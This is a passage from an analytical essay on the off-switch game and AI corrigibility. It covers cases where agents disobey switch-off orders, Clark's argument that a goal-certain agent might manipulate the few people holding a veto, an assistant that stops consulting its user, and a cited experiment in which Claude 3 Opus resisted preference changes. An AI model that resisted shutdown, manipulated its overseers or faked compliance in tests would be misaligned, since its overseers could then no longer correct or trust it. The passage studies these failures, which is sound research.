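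A worst-case rule would expose this failure if the list of possible goals included the right one. Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.1 to people wanting neither paperclips nor staples. Ignoring any loss from learning, staying on is worth 90 on average, so an expected-utility machine stays on. In the worst case, staying on is worth 0 and switching off is worth 60, so a maxmin machine lets people switch it off. If the list contains only paperclips and staples, the maxmin machine stays on too.

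Repeated decisions weaken deference even when the prior is good. Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) describes a game of 100 rounds in which the human tells the machine to switch off after its first proposal. The machine infers that the proposal was bad, but it has 99 rounds left to find a better one, so instead of switching off it does nothing for a round and then proposes something else. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "off" solves this, because "off" then means that nothing the machine could propose is worth having. Freedman and Gleave add that the disobedient machines in their examples usually pause or gather information and are unlikely to carry out the rejected plan, so such failures may be far from catastrophic.

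In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) examines an agent that is certain of its goal. The agent can no longer learn anything from human oversight, so the human veto is only a risk to its plans. Even if its goal is human welfare, it may then want to make a veto less likely. It has no reason to harm the population, but it might manipulate the few people who hold the veto, whose welfare is a tiny part of the total. If 1,000 people out of a billion hold it, then under Clark's assumptions manipulating them can be worthwhile for the agent whenever this recovers more than a millionth of what the goal could achieve, provided the gain also outweighs the other downsides of manipulation.

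Clark's argument doesn't apply to an agent that is still unsure of its objective, or to one that is sure of its objective but expects people to catch its mistakes in pursuing it. Doubt about how the world works can therefore still be a reason for oversight once an agent is sure of its objective.

Designers could also stop relying on uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent separate values for deferring, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth and limiting side effects, all of which take priority over its task. Nayebi proves that such an agent defers in the partially observable off-switch game. Deferring this way may lower the payoff, however. In the file-deletion example, always asking gives a payoff of 1 instead of 7/4 unless the assistant can tell the user which code it has.

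### When the assistant can ask someone else

The assistant may not need Alice's answer if it can learn her tastes elsewhere. In the usual two-outcome hotel example, asking is worth 16 more than booking immediately. If the assistant first reads her old hotel reviews, which correctly predict what she wants 98% of the time, asking her afterwards adds only about 1 on average.

If Alice also answers correctly 98% of the time, and her errors are independent of those in the reviews, the assistant no longer always asks. When the reviews suggest that she wouldn't want the room, it asks her, since it might otherwise miss a gain of 60. When they suggest that she would, it puts the probability that she wants the room at 0.987. It then books without asking, because booking is worth 58.7 and asking is worth 58.0. Alice is therefore consulted only about rooms the assistant would otherwise have passed over,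 and can no longer veto the ones it means to book.

A robot also has reason to avoid asking because questions take up its owner's time. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that checks with its owner before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would rarely do anything unwelcome, but it would be so annoying that nobody would keep it. A robot that takes its owner's time into account will prefer old records whenever they are nearly as good as asking.

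Under a worst-case rule, the assistant's choice depends on which source it distrusts. If the reviews suggest that Alice wants the room, but the assistant thinks they could be right as little as 80% of the time, it asks her. Its worst case is 50.3 from asking and 45.7 from booking. If it trusts the reviews and doubts Alice, it has even less reason to ask her.

### What trained models can show

These arguments concern agents with explicit probabilities and utilities. Developers train language models by repeatedly adjusting a network's internal numbers to improve its score. Astral Codex Ten observes that this process has no natural place for uncertainty about the objective. Russell answered that this is true only of deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that designers can program directly.

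In simple learning systems, researchers can test whether uncertainty causes deference by changing only the uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* does this in simulations, where a robot without any uncertainty never deferred. But the robot's designers had programmed it to maximise expected utility, so the result confirms the reasoning behind the theorem without showing that a language model reasons that way.

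The behaviour of language models is harder to interpret. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces material by MIRI researchers, cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences. It also warns that a model trained on human text may accept correction in tests because it is playing a role, and may behave differently once it is more capable. Clark wrote in August 2026 that researchers still disagreed about how often trained systems treat their goals as settled, and that nobody had tested whether such systems assume their own competence.

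A language model that asks Alice whether she really wants the hotel may be unsure of her tastes. It may also ask because its developers rewarded clarifying questions, or because it is imitating the human assistants in its training data. Or it may know her tastes but be unsure whether the hotel is quiet.

The off-switch game could help to separate these causes. In the game, an uncertain agent gains less from asking when it is more confident or when the human is less reliable. A model that asks because it is uncertain should therefore ask less often after learning that Alice loved the hotel on five earlier visits, or that her toddler will answer for her. If it still asks just as often, a trained habit is the more likely explanation.

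Doubt about the noise would also produce the predicted pattern, so the pattern alone wouldn't show that the model was unsure of its objective. Researchers could separate the two kinds of doubt by offering the model a reliable website with facts about the hotel. A model unsure only about the noise should consult the website and stop asking Alice, while one unsure of her tastes should still ask her.

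A habit of asking Alice might be safer than uncertainty in several of the cases above, because it wouldn't weaken as the model grew more confident or began to distrust her answers. It would resemble Bewley's inertia, with asking as the status quo, and would last only if training had made it strong enough to outweigh the model's other reasons to act.
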